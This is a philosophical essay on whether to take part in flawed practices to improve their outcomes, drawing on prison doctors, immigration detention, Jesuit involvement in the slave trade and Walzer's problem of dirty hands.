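# Dirty hands and flawed practices: whether to take part in order to improve the outcome

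## The question and the ideas it depends on

People sometimes take part in an institution they believe is wrong because they expect to make its results less bad. For example, an official might stay on under a government she considers unjust so that she can soften its orders, or a doctor might take a post in a prison where the guards beat inmates. Moral philosophers disagree about whether people act well when they take part in such flawed practices, meaning organised activities that are unjust or unwise as a whole and that no participant can end alone.

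*The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) describes a doctor summoned by the authorities to treat a prisoner who has been severely beaten under interrogation. His outlook is poor, but prompt expert care would greatly improve it. The doctor expects the interrogators to torture him again once he is well enough. She thinks the torture is wrong, but she cannot stop it. Her professional duties conflict, because the same United Nations resolution forbids doctors any complicity in torture (any share of responsibility for a wrong that others carry out) and requires them to act in the patient's best interest.

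### Three options

Put generally, the choice looks like this. A practice is flawed as a whole, it will probably continue whatever one person or organisation does, and that person or organisation can:

1. join, and make the results less bad;
2. stay out and keep silent;
3. stay out and oppose the practice.

Refusing and joining can each take several forms. A doctor who turns down the prison post and says nothing leaves the prisoner to whoever takes it instead. A doctor who turns it down and speaks publicly about the prison may do more for him, or for later prisoners, than she could have done at his bedside. *Resistance and the delivery of healthcare in Australian immigration detention centres* lists clinicians' possible responses to immigration detention, from giving care without challenging the authorities, through mild subversion and activism, to "retreat". Lepora and Millum suggest that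 a doctor who takes part should secretly gather evidence of torture for investigators, so some opposition is possible from inside.

Officers of the US Public Health Service, a uniformed corps of roughly 5,000 health workers, have responded differently to assignments in immigration detention. According to KFF Health News' *Public Health Workers Are Quitting Over Assignments to Guantánamo*, Rebekah Stewart, a nurse, learned in April 2025 that the Service had selected her for the detention operation at Guantánamo Bay. She pleaded with the office that arranged the postings, and it found another nurse to go in her place. When she was then ordered to a detention centre in Texas, she resigned after ten years of service, giving up the prospect of a pension. She now speaks publicly against the deployments, and told NPR for *Some Public Health Service officers deployed in detention centers suffer 'moral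 distress'* (2026) that officers can do more that way than by staying in. Other officers stayed, including a clinician who told NPR that she was serving the detainees and not the immigration agency, and that the men she treated called her and her colleagues "angels".

People disagree politically about whether American immigration detention is a flawed practice. Admiral Brian Christine, who oversees the service, rejects the resigning officers' view of their duty and warns that they "risk abandoning the very individuals we pledged to serve". The officers face the kind of dilemma described above because they think the practice is wrong.

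### Consequences and constraints

Consequentialists judge a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. On their view, the prison doctor should compare the world in which she treats the man with the world in which she does not, and choose the better. They disagree about what makes a world better. Some count only welfare, while others also count fair distribution, or even how many rights people violate. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains, they generally agree that everyone has the same reason to bring about good states of affairs, regardless of whose actions produce them, so they count a beating as equally bad whether a stranger or the doctor carries it out.

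Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. A deontological constraint is a rule against a kind of act that applies even when breaking it would have better consequences, including when breaking it once would prevent other people from breaking it more often. Suppose the prison governor offers to cancel five interrogations under torture if the doctor will conduct one herself. A consequentialist compares one session with five and, if nothing else is at stake, tells her to accept. A deontologist who recognises a constraint against torture tells her to refuse, even though more torture will follow.

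Some deontologists treat such constraints as absolute. Rawling notes in *Deontology* that others defend threshold constraints, which hold only up to a certain point. On a threshold view, the doctor must refuse when five sessions are at stake but might be free to accept if the number were five thousand. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write in *Deontological ethics* that exceptions are usually justified by the need to avoid catastrophe.

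Deontologists need not tell the doctor to leave her patient, because she does not torture anyone by treating him. Some deontologists think constraints govern what a person intends, and a doctor who wants her patient to live does not intend the torture, even if she foresees the next interrogation. Others think constraints govern what a person causes, and many of them distinguish causing an evil from enabling someone else to cause it. On either view, a constraint against torture may leave her free to treat him. A deontologist who thinks she should not work in the prison at all needs a separate rule against taking part in others' wrongdoing, and has to say how much help counts as taking part.

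### Justification and excuse

People who have worked inside a flawed practice tend to defend themselves with either a justification or an excuse. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* retells an example from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who drops a tea tray on purpose, to create a distraction because an emotional outburst is about to happen, can offer a justification, while someone who drops it because a wasp stung him can offer an excuse. *Excuse, justification and collapse* sets out the traditional view that a person who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, all things considered, whereas a person who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies being fully to blame.

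Lepora and Millum sort the prison doctor's possible defences in this way. The benefit to the prisoner can justify what she does. A credible threat to her life or her family might excuse it. They mention an Iraqi doctor whom the authorities executed for refusing to take part in torture, and think many people would judge that his refusal went beyond what duty required. A promotion or a larger salary would neither justify nor excuse what she does.

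The distinction between justification and excuse is harder to apply when someone joins in the honest but mistaken belief that she will do good. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, a study in the philosophy of criminal law, Edwards (2025) gives the example of a man who rushes at someone, shouting and waving a samurai sword, but who in fact poses no threat. Edwards holds that the person who kills him in reasonable fear has an excuse but no justification, because the facts gave no reason to kill. By the same reasoning, a doctor who reasonably expected to reduce the beatings, but whose presence only helped the guards to prolong them, would have an excuse. This view is contested. According to *Justifications and Excuses*, part of the disagreement is over whether justification belongs primarily to actions or to the people who perform them. Those who attach it to people find it easier to call the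 careful but unlucky doctor justified. The point affects nearly everyone who joins a flawed practice to improve it, because they act on a prediction that may be wrong.

In the reverse case, the results are good but the reasoning is poor. Suppose a doctor takes the prison post purely for the pay and happens to save several lives. On what Edwards calls the simple view, the facts alone justify her. He also explores a stricter view, which additionally requires her to have reasoned well enough that she would have had an excuse if the facts had been different. On that view she has no justification, though the prisoners are just as well off.

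### Ideal and nonideal theory

In a just society the doctor's problem would not arise, since no guard would beat anyone. John Rawls, the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), built most of his theory for roughly that kind of society. According to Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, what Rawls called ideal theory assumes that everyone complies with the demands of justice that apply to them, and that economic and social conditions are favourable enough for justice to be achievable. Nonideal theory drops one or both of these assumptions. Rawls wanted to complete ideal theory first because he thought it would give a systematic grasp of the harder problems of injustice.

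The doctor has to decide what to do under nonideal compliance, when other people do not do what morality requires of them. Critics of Rawls, in Valentini's summary, doubt that ideal theory helps her much, because it allows her to recognise that the guards fall short but leaves open how she should respond.

Copying what one would do in a just society can make things worse. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate this in *Partial Compliance Theory* with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures a patient's pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B removes the nausea. The patient should take both pills if he has them, but it does not follow that he should take pill A if pill B runs out. The same may be true of prisons. Prisons ought to have doctors where guards are decent and complaints reach an honest inspector. Without the decent guards and the inspector,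 whether a doctor should still work there is a separate question, and the answer could go either way.

One difficulty for nonideal theory is deciding how much wrongdoing to take as given. Kugelberg and Stemplowska ask whether a theorist who assumes that people will never act better than they do now has conceded too much. The claim that a practice "will probably continue" is a forecast of this sort, and the people who rely on it may be able to make it false. Lepora and Millum allow that a government might find it harder to continue torture if enough doctors refused to be involved. They add that a single doctor usually has no real evidence that her refusal would have any such effect, and that without this evidence she should not neglect a patient who needs her now. That seems right for a single doctor, but it is less clearly right for a medical association, because its decision could itself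 bring about a collective refusal.

### Four questions in one

"Should she have worked there?" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the rest.

**Does joining improve the outcome?** The answer depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as better. Lepora and Millum argue that only the prisoner can decide whether it is preferable to survive and face more torture or to avoid it at a higher risk of death, so the doctor should ask him if he is conscious and competent. Effects beyond the individual patient also count. Jonathan White, a former Public Health Service commander, told NPR that no amount of professional care can stop a mass deportation system from harming people's health. Some clinicians also fear that their presence makes the institution look respectable, which could leave prisoners as a group worse off even if a doctor helps every patient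 she sees.

**Is joining permissible?** For a consequentialist who thinks people must always do what is best, the answer follows from the outcome. On other views, a constraint can forbid an act that would improve matters, and an act can be permissible without being the best one available. Edwards gives the example of going for a late drink with a friend, which is permissible even though his reasons for an early night may outweigh his reasons for going. The doctor might likewise be free either to take the post or to turn it down.

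**Does joining leave guilt behind?** A person can make a justified choice and still owe something, such as an apology or repair, to those she wronged by it. What she still owes is called the moral remainder. Feelings are uncertain evidence of it. In *Healthcare in a system of punishment*, some of the jail and prison clinicians interviewed described a sense of "complicity" that persisted despite their best efforts to provide care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the philosopher Kai Nielsen replied to cases of this general kind that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. A person has dirty hands when she does what is best or required and still does a wrong by doing it. Those who believe this can happen think that the guilt can be real.

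**May others blame the participant?** Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, distinguishes judging that an act is wrong from judging that the agent is to blame for it. A prison psychologist, under threat of death, might record a prisoner's terror of spiders, which the interrogators then exploit. She would have made the outcome worse and probably acted wrongly, and she may feel guilty for the rest of her life, but few people would be in a position to condemn her. Lepora and Millum apply a similar distinction to professional codes. They would keep the flat ban on medical complicity in torture, partly because a doctor who wants to refuse can cite it, but would not expel every doctor who breaks it, since some do so for their patients' sake.

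### The purist and the pragmatic answer

Two rival views on whether taking part is permissible recur in the debate. The purist view is that one should not take part in a seriously wrong practice, even if doing so would improve its results. The doctor should therefore decline the post, whether or not she then opposes the prison from outside.

According to the pragmatic answer, one may take part, and on some versions should, when doing so would lead to better results than staying out. The doctor may therefore accept the post if she would do more good there than by staying silent or protesting from outside.

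## The Jesuits and the Portuguese slave trade

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Portuguese merchants bought people in Africa and Asia and sold them overseas. Catholic priests then faced a choice like the prison doctor's. The Jesuits, a religious order approved by the pope in 1540, had contact with this trade at nearly every stage. They heard merchants' confessions, baptised captives and advised kings. They also owned and sold enslaved people.

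The doctor thinks the torture is wrong whoever the victim is, whereas most Jesuits thought that slavery was sometimes lawful. They worried about whether the merchants had a lawful claim to the particular people they were selling. Some Jesuits tried to check, others decided that checking was unnecessary, and a few refused to have anything to do with slave owners.

### Lawful and unlawful captives

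Theologians of the time held that a slave owner needed a "title", meaning a past event that had turned a free person into a slave. They commonly accepted four titles. A soldier could enslave an enemy he had captured in a just war, on the reasoning that he might have killed him instead. A court could sentence a criminal to slavery. A person in desperate need could sell himself, or a parent could sell a child. The child of an enslaved mother inherited her status.

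Three of these already appear in the *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century Castilian law code. *Jesuit Arguments for Voluntary Slavery in Japan and Brazil* explains that the code covered enemies of the faith captured in war, the children of female servants, and free people who chose to be sold. It set five conditions for a self-sale. The person had to consent, receive part of the price, know that he was free and be at least twenty years old, and the buyer had to believe that the person was already a slave. The last condition comes from a Roman rule against swindlers who let a friend sell them, took a share of the money and then claimed their freedom. Theologians later applied the idea to hungry people, even though they were not committing fraud.

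Jesuits in Brazil disagreed about self-sale as early as the 1560s. Quirício Caxa thought that a father in great need could sell his son, and that an adult could sell himself. Manuel da Nóbrega, who had led the first Jesuit mission there, answered that the need had to be extreme, and that the colonists had often created it by terrorising the people who then "chose" to sell themselves. Colonists who had caused the need could hardly use it to justify owning those people.

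Luis de Molina (1535–1600), a Spanish Jesuit who taught for many years in Portugal, wrote the order's most influential treatment of the subject. According to *Impressions of Luis de Molina about the Trade of African Slaves*, he drew on Roman law, canon law and Aristotle's *Politics*, but did not base his argument on Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, someone too weak in body or mind to support himself, who decides to serve another person, is not a slave. If nobody is a slave by nature, whether a captive was justly enslaved depends on what happened to him.

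A person whom raiders had kidnapped was therefore still rightfully free, however many times he had been sold since. Anyone who knowingly held him had to release and compensate him. Theologians told buyers to check that the seller had valid title before they bought a captive.

Bartolomé de las Casas, the Dominican friar who campaigned against the enslavement of Native Americans, advised the Spanish king to let colonists import Africans so that the Indians could go free. He did not check how the Portuguese obtained their captives. Once he learned, he concluded that they had enslaved Africans as unjustly as the Spanish had enslaved the Indians. In a later account, written in the third person and quoted in Gaetano (2020), he feared that "his ignorance and his good intentions" might not clear him before God. He no longer claimed that his advice was justified, and he doubted that he even had an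 excuse, presumably because he could have asked.

### What Molina found

Molina questioned merchants and others who knew the trade, and published his findings in the first volume of *De iustitia et iure* ("On Justice and Right") in 1593. The chapters on slavery are available in English as *On Slavery and the Slave Trade* (2024).

Molina examined the trade region by region and found that Portuguese buyers took almost no interest in whether captives had been lawfully enslaved. They paid the African sellers who brought captives to them without asking where the captives came from. Many of the wars that supplied the market seemed to him closer to robbery than to just war. Rulers enslaved people for trivial offences, and sometimes their families too. Parents sold children for trinkets when no famine forced them to. Molina never visited Africa and relied on what people in Portugal told him. But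 merchants had good reason to make their business sound respectable, so their admissions carry some weight.

Molina thought it far more likely than not that the merchants who bought people in Africa and carried them away were acting unjustly and committing mortal sin. The only exception was a merchant in "invincible ignorance", meaning that he could not have discovered the truth with reasonable effort, and Molina would not vouch that any of them was in that position.

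He did not ask for an end to slavery, or even to the trade. He held that merchants had to establish a lawful title to a captive before buying, and should not buy if they could not. The king, his officials and the bishops responsible for the African ports had a duty to investigate and to stop unlawful sales. Confessors had to raise the matter with the people who came to them, and could refuse to absolve a merchant who would not change his ways. He also did not accept that spreading Christianity excused force. He preferred to send a small party of only missionaries, who would negotiate and enter a territory in peace.

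Molina was gentler with later buyers. A householder in Lisbon who had bought a slave in good faith and later began to have doubts had to investigate, but he could keep the slave if he could not resolve his doubts. Molina was applying an ordinary rule of property law, under which an honest possessor wins when the evidence is unclear. Applied to people, the rule perversely weakened a captive's claim to freedom the further merchants carried him, because the evidence got worse with each resale and with distance from the place of capture.

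Tomás de Mercado, a Dominican who had written a handbook for merchants a generation earlier, gave simpler advice. Montes D'Oca names him among the first authors to discuss Black slavery, along with Domingo de Soto, Fernando Oliveira and the jurist Bartolomé Frías de Albornoz. Mercado accepted the usual titles, but thought fraud and violence were so common in the trade that a merchant should keep out of it. He and Molina differed mainly over whether a buyer on the coast could find out what had happened to a captive in the interior. Molina's own evidence supports Mercado on this point, because hardly any of the merchants Molina heard about had tried to find out.

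### Licences in Japan

In Japan, missionaries did some of the checking themselves. Portuguese merchants began buying people there in the mid-sixteenth century. Some were captives from Japan's civil wars, and others had been sold by their poor families. King Sebastian of Portugal banned the enslavement of Japanese people in 1570, after missionaries complained that the trade was harming their work, but the merchants largely ignored him.

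*Jesuits and the Problem of Slavery in Early Modern Japan* (Ehalt, 2017) examines a history in which missionaries responded to the trade by licensing individual purchases. A merchant presented the person he had bought, and a missionary considered the circumstances and signed a paper, which often limited the servitude to a fixed number of years. The missionaries defended the system as the lesser evil, because they could not stop the merchants from buying and ten years of service was better than a lifetime. This is a clear early example of the pragmatic answer. The system's weak point was enforcement, since a missionary in Nagasaki had no way to make an owner in Goa release someone when the ten years were up.

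In 1587 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was unifying Japan, demanded that Gaspar Coelho, the head of the Jesuit mission, explain why the Portuguese bought Japanese people and shipped them abroad. Coelho replied that the Portuguese bought them because the Japanese sold them. He said that the missionaries regretted the trade and that Hideyoshi could easily end it by forbidding the lords of the ports to sell people. The trade was one of several complaints Hideyoshi had against the missionaries, and he ordered them to leave the country, though for years he did little to enforce the order.

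Even so, the missionaries went on issuing licences for some years. Hideyoshi's invasions of Korea, which began in 1592, brought large numbers of Korean captives to the Nagasaki market and made it still harder to pretend that anyone had checked whether each person had been lawfully enslaved. Bishop Pedro Martins, who reached Nagasaki in 1596, moved to excommunicate merchants who bought people and shipped them out. His successor, Luís de Cerqueira, consulted senior Jesuits in September 1598. They supported the excommunication and wanted the Crown to impose an effective ban.

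By then the missionaries had reasons of self-interest as well as conscience to stop issuing the papers, because their connection with slaving was endangering the whole mission. Some merchants carried on without the papers, so the missionaries had been right that the trade could survive without their help. It is harder to say how large the trade would have grown if they had never helped.

### Sandoval's question and Brandaon's answer

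Alonso de Sandoval spent decades meeting slave ships from Africa when they landed in Cartagena, in what is now Colombia. He had read Molina and was uneasy about what he saw, so he wrote to Luis Brandaon, a fellow Jesuit in the Angolan port of Luanda, to ask whether the people arriving from there had been lawfully captured.

In *Letter to Father Sandoval*, dated 12 March 1610, Brandaon replied that Sandoval "should have no scruples on this point". He wrote that the Board of Conscience in Lisbon, which advised the Crown on moral questions, had already considered it. Learned bishops in the African ports had raised no objection, and neither had the Jesuits in Angola and Brazil, who bought slaves for their own use. He also argued that because the traders who carried captives across the ocean had bought them in good faith, colonists could buy from the traders in good faith too. Brandaon conceded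 that if anyone ought to worry, it was people like himself in Luanda, who bought from sellers who might have stolen the captives. He could have told the traders, who did not know this.

He also advised Sandoval against questioning the captives. He thought they would all claim to have been stolen, in the hope of being set free. He admitted that some really had been stolen, and that local rulers had sold others for very slight offences. But he believed that these were few, and that no investigation could pick them out from the ten or twelve thousand people who left the port every year. In his view, stopping the shipments for their sake would mean losing the many souls who found salvation through baptism.

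If nobody can tell which captives are unlawful, Brandaon cannot know that there are only a few. He had dismissed the testimony of the captives, who knew most about how they were taken, and Molina's inquiries found evidence of many more unlawful captives. The argument about souls is also flawed, because missionaries could preach in Angola without anyone being shipped to Cartagena.

Sandoval printed the reply in the treatise on Africans and their salvation that he published in 1627. He also recorded the misgivings of people in the trade, including the opinion that Africans would fight half as many wars if they knew that no Europeans would come to buy the captives. That opinion damages Brandaon's case more than any number of kidnappings does, because it suggests that buyers were helping to cause the wars that supposedly gave them title to the captives.

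Sandoval left the question of lawfulness to Molina and other scholars, and put his effort into baptism. He suspected that priests in Africa had baptised many captives hurriedly and without explanation, which might make the sacrament invalid. So he went on board the ships with interpreters, asked people what had happened to them at the port of departure, and baptised them again if their answers were unsatisfactory. He evidently thought he could interview captives individually and believe what they said, but he did not use the same method to find out who ought to go free.

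Many other Jesuits had doubts and still bought slaves, and a doctrine called probabilism made this easier. Probabilists held that one may act on an opinion that has solid support from good reasons or respected authorities, even if the opposite opinion has more support. A buyer who could cite a few reputable theologians who thought his purchase might be lawful therefore did not need to show that it probably was. Diego de Avendaño (1594–1688), a Jesuit who worked in Peru, raised serious objections to the trade, and historians still disagree about whether he condemned it outright. But he also listed considerations that could ease a buyer's conscience, among them that the king allowed the trade and that bishops and religious orders kept slaves.

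The last of these is circular. Jesuits bought slaves because learned men permitted it, and the purchases then helped persuade others that it was permissible. Pich, in *The Ideology of Black Slavery*, treats scholastic writing of this period as part of an ideology that helped justify and sustain slavery. Some of the writers he has in mind criticized the trade, but a theologian who explained which captives a merchant could lawfully buy was also telling him that some purchases were lawful.

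### The order as owner and seller

The Jesuits also had a financial stake in the answer. Pickard's *Saving Souls, Enslaving Bodies* (2010) traces a slave-trading network that the order ran between 1580 and 1650, from the port at Cartagena, where Sandoval worked, to a dozen sugar and wine plantations on the coast of Peru. He argues that the Jesuits gave enslaved Africans a place in the Church that protected some of their traditions, but he does not absolve them of the trade's cruelty.

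Jesuits in North America were still holding slaves two centuries later. In 1838 the order's Maryland province sold 272 people, and according to the Creighton Archives' *Jesuits in the United States*, Georgetown University owes its continued existence to the sale. *Listening to Our History* (1996), an essay on Jesuit slaveholding, covers the maltreatment that preceded the sale and the disgrace of Thomas Mulledy, the Jesuit who arranged it. Jan Roothaan, the head of the order in Rome, had approved the sale on condition that the buyers keep families together and let them practise their religion, and that the province not spend the proceeds on its debts. Mulledy went ahead without securing all of these conditions, and some families were split up. Much like the licences in Japan, Roothaan's conditions allowed a distant superior to approve a sale he could not supervise.

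The Jesuits now call their past slaveholding a sin in the Jesuit Conference's *Where Do We Go From Here*, which also records that the Conference's president, Tim Kesicki, apologised for it in 2017. Pope Leo XIV has since formally apologised for the Church's part in the enslavement of African people, an apology that Braxton (2026) calls "long overdue" in *Paragraph 176 of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and Pope Leo XIV’s apology*. A moral remainder, in the sense explained earlier, is what someone owes after a justified choice. Neither apology fits that sense, because the order does not claim that its slaveholding was justified.

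### Those who refused

Two Jesuits in Brazil objected at the time. Miguel Garcia, who taught theology at the college in Bahia, wrote to the head of the order in 1583 that he could not stomach the number of slaves the college owned. He had come to doubt that anyone in Brazil held slaves lawfully, and he refused to hear the confessions of slave owners, including his fellow Jesuits. Gonçalo Leite, another teacher at the college, held similar views. Their superiors sent Garcia back to Europe in 1583 and Leite in 1586. The college kept its slaves, and slave owners could still confess to other priests.

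Garcia and Leite achieved something by refusing. A confessor who absolves a slave owner in effect tells him he may carry on, and they had stopped doing this. But their superiors could easily replace them, and once they had left Brazil they could do little for anyone enslaved there.

A century later two Capuchins, members of a branch of the Franciscan order, went further. Francisco José de Jaca and Epifanio de Moirans met in Havana in 1681. They preached that slave owners had to free their slaves and pay them for their past work, and they refused to absolve owners who would not. The authorities arrested them and sent them to Spain. Each wrote a treatise defending his position, Jaca in 1681 and Moirans in 1682.

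They used much the same legal vocabulary as Molina but drew the opposite practical conclusion. They argued that people are free by nature, so the burden of proof lies on whoever claims to own them, and the owners of Africans could not meet it. They thought the trade was so unjust that a buyer could not rely on the chance that his own captive had been lawfully enslaved. Moirans directed much of his treatise at the excuses from moral theology that buyers had used to ease their consciences, including appeals to good faith and to the opinions of respected authors. If he was right, Molina's householder in Lisbon could not keep a slave merely because he could find no further evidence.

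Oliveira had made a related point in 1555, when he wrote that without buyers there would be no wicked sellers. In 1573, Albornoz rejected the idea that Africans' bodies should be enslaved in exchange for the freedom of their souls. Educated Catholics had been publishing such objections for decades, so nobody can defend the inspectors and licensers by saying that the objections had not occurred to anyone yet.

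The Capuchins had some success in Rome. In March 1686 the Holy Office, the Church's highest doctrinal court, answered questions they had put to it. It ruled that nobody could buy people whom others had captured by force or fraud, even when they were sold together with lawful slaves. Buyers had to find out whether the people on sale had been lawfully enslaved, and owners had to free and compensate those whom they held unjustly. Molina had proposed much the same rules ninety years before. Merchants and governments largely ignored the ruling, as they had his proposals.

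### The inspector at the slave port

Most people in this history thought slavery could be lawful, and many gained from it, so the choice of whether to take part is easier to see in an invented case.

Suppose merchants ship 1,000 captives a year from a port, and a priest there believes that all of them are entitled to go free. The governor offers him a post as inspector. He could question the captives and release anyone who doesn't meet the legal tests for slavery, but he would have to sign a certificate for everyone else stating that they are lawful slaves. If he accepts, some captives will go home instead of being shipped overseas. But buyers will see a respected priest's name on the other captives' papers and have less reason to question whether they were lawfully enslaved. This effect is called legitimation, the support a practice gains because respected people are seen to take part in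 it.

A strict purist would say no at once, because the priest would be certifying hundreds of people a year as lawful slaves while believing that none of them is. He would be lying in writing as well as helping the merchants. Whether his disapproval of their aims lessens his share in the wrong depends on the distinction between formal and material cooperation. For anyone who does not think the lie settles the question, at least three facts matter.

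Suppose the inspector frees 5 per cent of the captives he examines. If the merchants bring 1,000 captives, as before, 50 go free and 950 sail. But if his certificates reassure overseas buyers so much that the merchants bring 1,100, he frees 55 and 1,045 sail, which is 45 more than if he had stayed away. If he frees a fraction *f* of the captives, inspection reduces the number who sail only if the trade grows by less than *f* / (1 − *f*). When he frees 5 per cent, that limit is about 5.3 per cent.

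Even this calculation overstates the good he does. It leaves out the people who die in the additional raids and on the march to the coast. It also assumes that the people he frees stay free, although someone released hundreds of miles from home may be captured again on the way back. On the other hand, 50 people a year is a lot to abandon over an increase in demand that may never happen. By Brandaon's figures, freeing one captive in a hundred at Luanda would have meant freeing 100 to 120 people a year.

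**Would the trade stop without the certificates?** If the merchants cannot sell anyone without certificates, the priest should refuse to issue them, since his refusal would spare all 1,000 people. Usually he can only guess whether refusing would stop the trade. If it has a 5 per cent chance of closing the port for the year, it spares 50 people on average, as many as he would free by inspecting. This assumes that the certificates do not make the trade grow and that the merchants cannot load their ships somewhere else. One priest's refusal probably has a much smaller chance of closing the port, as Garcia's and Leite's experience suggests. The Jesuits as an order were in a stronger position, because merchants wanted absolution and kings wanted theologians' approval. If the confessors in Lisbon, Luanda and Bahia had all done what Molina asked, which the order never tried, the merchants would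 have had far more trouble finding someone to reassure them.

An inspector has real power if his refusal to sign a certificate keeps a captive off the ship. If the governor overrules him whenever he frees too many people, his main role is to provide a signature. The missionaries in Japan were somewhere in between, because they could refuse to license a purchase but could not stop the merchant from sailing with the person he had bought.

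The governor's offer also combines two jobs that could be separated. The priest could ask for the power to issue letters of freedom without signing certificates for the captives who sail. Buyers might still assume that he had approved the enslavement of everyone he did not free, so he would have to say publicly that he had not. If the governor agrees to this, the priest can help the captives he is able to free while doing much less harm to the others. If the governor insists on the certificates, that is good evidence that they are what he wanted from the priest all along.

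## Dirty hands: doing wrong to bring about good

The inspector at the slave port would free a few captives and sign false papers for the rest. Even if taking the post is the best thing he can do, the captives shipped on papers he signed still seem to have a complaint against him. Philosophers discuss cases like this as the problem of dirty hands.

### From Sartre to Walzer

The phrase comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, which opened in Paris in 1948. Hugo, a young Communist in an invented country during the Second World War, has orders to assassinate Hoederer, a party leader who wants to share power with the party's enemies. Hugo regards him as a traitor to his class. Hoederer says his own hands are filthy up to the elbows, and asks Hugo, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" The image is much older. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, link it to early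 Christian ideas of purity and sin, and to Pontius Pilate, who washed his hands of the death of a man he believed innocent.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) took up Hoederer's question in *Political Action*, a paper that philosophers still argue about. He answered that nobody governs innocently, not even the best politicians, but that they can still do the right thing. He thought an act of government may be exactly right by its consequences and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

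Walzer's first example is a decent man running in an election that he ought to win. He needs the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local organiser who controls votes, and the boss wants a say in who gets the contracts to build schools for the next four years. The candidate refuses even to consider it. Walzer has little sympathy for this refusal if the man merely finds the boss distasteful. But the candidate may have better reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that he cares more about holding office than about his cause. The deal might later prevent him from doing what he is running to do, and it is dishonest. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, his supporters should hope that he makes the deal anyway. They should also want the man who makes it to have scruples, presumably because a man without them would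 make the same deal when little was at stake.

In the other, more famous example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate, but rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to explode within twenty-four hours. His forces have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he orders the man tortured. Walzer was thinking of a good person caught up in the French war in Algeria.

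Walzer thinks this leader must do more than feel terrible, because he has done something wrong by his own standards and those of the people who voted for him. Walzer calls it a crime. He contrasts the leader with a soldier described by Augustine, who is sad to kill even in a just war but who, Augustine thought, does nothing wrong. Walzer writes of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", because he admits his guilt, whereas someone who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean.

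### Three guilty politicians

Walzer then asks what should happen to such a person afterwards, and finds three answers in earlier writers.

Machiavelli taught that a ruler who wants to found or reform a state must learn "how not to be good". On Walzer's reading, Machiavelli never pretends that cruelty becomes good when it works. A prince who uses it successfully wins glory, and other people forget his crimes. But Machiavelli doesn't say what the prince thinks of himself, or what penalty he should face.

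In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber described the inner life of a politician with dirty hands. This politician knows that using force puts his soul at risk, uses it anyway, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer admires this up to a point, but the politician chooses his own punishment, and nobody else can check whether he suffers as he claims.

In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian revolutionaries kill a grand duke and accept that they will hang for it, and their deaths atone for the killing. Walzer finds this the most attractive of the three models because it makes people ask what the crime was and what penalty would fit it. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which someone openly breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. But while the state punishes civil disobedience, no authority is ready to punish a politician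 who breaks a moral rule for the state's sake. Walzer concludes that citizens must punish such politicians themselves, and will dirty their own hands by doing so.

Many of his readers don't go that far. Neil Levy thinks it is immoral to punish someone who had no blameless option. According to Nick and de Wijze's summary, Cristina Roadevin proposes "no-fault forgiveness", which means condemning what the politician did while recognising the good he achieved by it.

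### Where the contradiction lies

Walzer's view of the leader can be set out as an argument:

1. On balance, the leader ought to order the torture.
2. The order wrongs the prisoner.
3. Anyone who knowingly wrongs another person is guilty of something.
4. So the leader is guilty of doing what he ought to do.

This sounds odd, but it is a contradiction only if we add that an act which wrongs someone is wrong, and that a person ought not, on balance, to do a wrong act. Then the leader both ought and ought not to give the order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of dirty hands mean that the whole act, in its actual circumstances, is wrong and that the leader should still do it. They can't avoid the contradiction by saying that the order is right in one respect and wrong in another, since that is true of nearly every hard choice.

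One response is that something else, such as political necessity, sometimes overrides morality, so the leader does what is morally wrong for a stronger reason. This is consistent, but its defenders must explain what necessity is and why it should override morality. Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in the Belsen concentration camp, recorded an argument with a fellow Marxist, a professor who thought that the need to survive had suspended morality in the camp, a view she fully understood but thought was wrong.

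Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, treats the conflict as one within morality and rejects the last of the added assumptions. On her view, a wrong act can be permissible, or even required, without being any less wrong. "Wrong" here means that the act breaks a duty that is still in force, while "ought" expresses the overall verdict. This removes the contradiction but leaves open whether a duty can stay in force after stronger reasons have defeated it.

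### Does the order wrong the prisoner?

Consequentialists say it doesn't. If the torture saves hundreds of people and nothing else could have saved them, the order was right, and the leader is not guilty of anything, however guilty he feels.

Walzer considers three versions of this reply. In the simplest, the leader should judge every choice afresh by its likely results. If he does so conscientiously, he may make a terrible mistake, but he can't commit a crime. Walzer objects that nobody's moral life is like this, because people share rules with others and have to explain themselves when they break them.

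A more careful consequentialist treats rules as summaries of what has usually worked. On this view, a leader who breaks one after proper thought could even be proud of himself. Walzer points out that people rarely talk this way. When Hamlet tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind", he justifies what he is doing but also admits that it is cruel.

The subtlest version, which Walzer takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, treats guilt as a useful habit. Someone who feels guilty whenever he breaks the rule against torture will not break it lightly. So it is good to bring people up to feel that way, even though they will sometimes feel guilty about an act that was right. Walzer replies that feeling guilty depends on believing that you are guilty. A leader who accepts Hare's explanation no longer believes this about himself, so the useful feeling is likely to fade.

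That is a problem for anyone who wants to teach the theory to politicians, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Walzer allows that some people may keep feeling guilty out of a kind of superstition. A consequentialist could also accept that the theory is true but that politicians are better off not believing it. To show that the order wrongs the prisoner, Walzer needs an argument about the prisoner, but most of his paper is about the politician.

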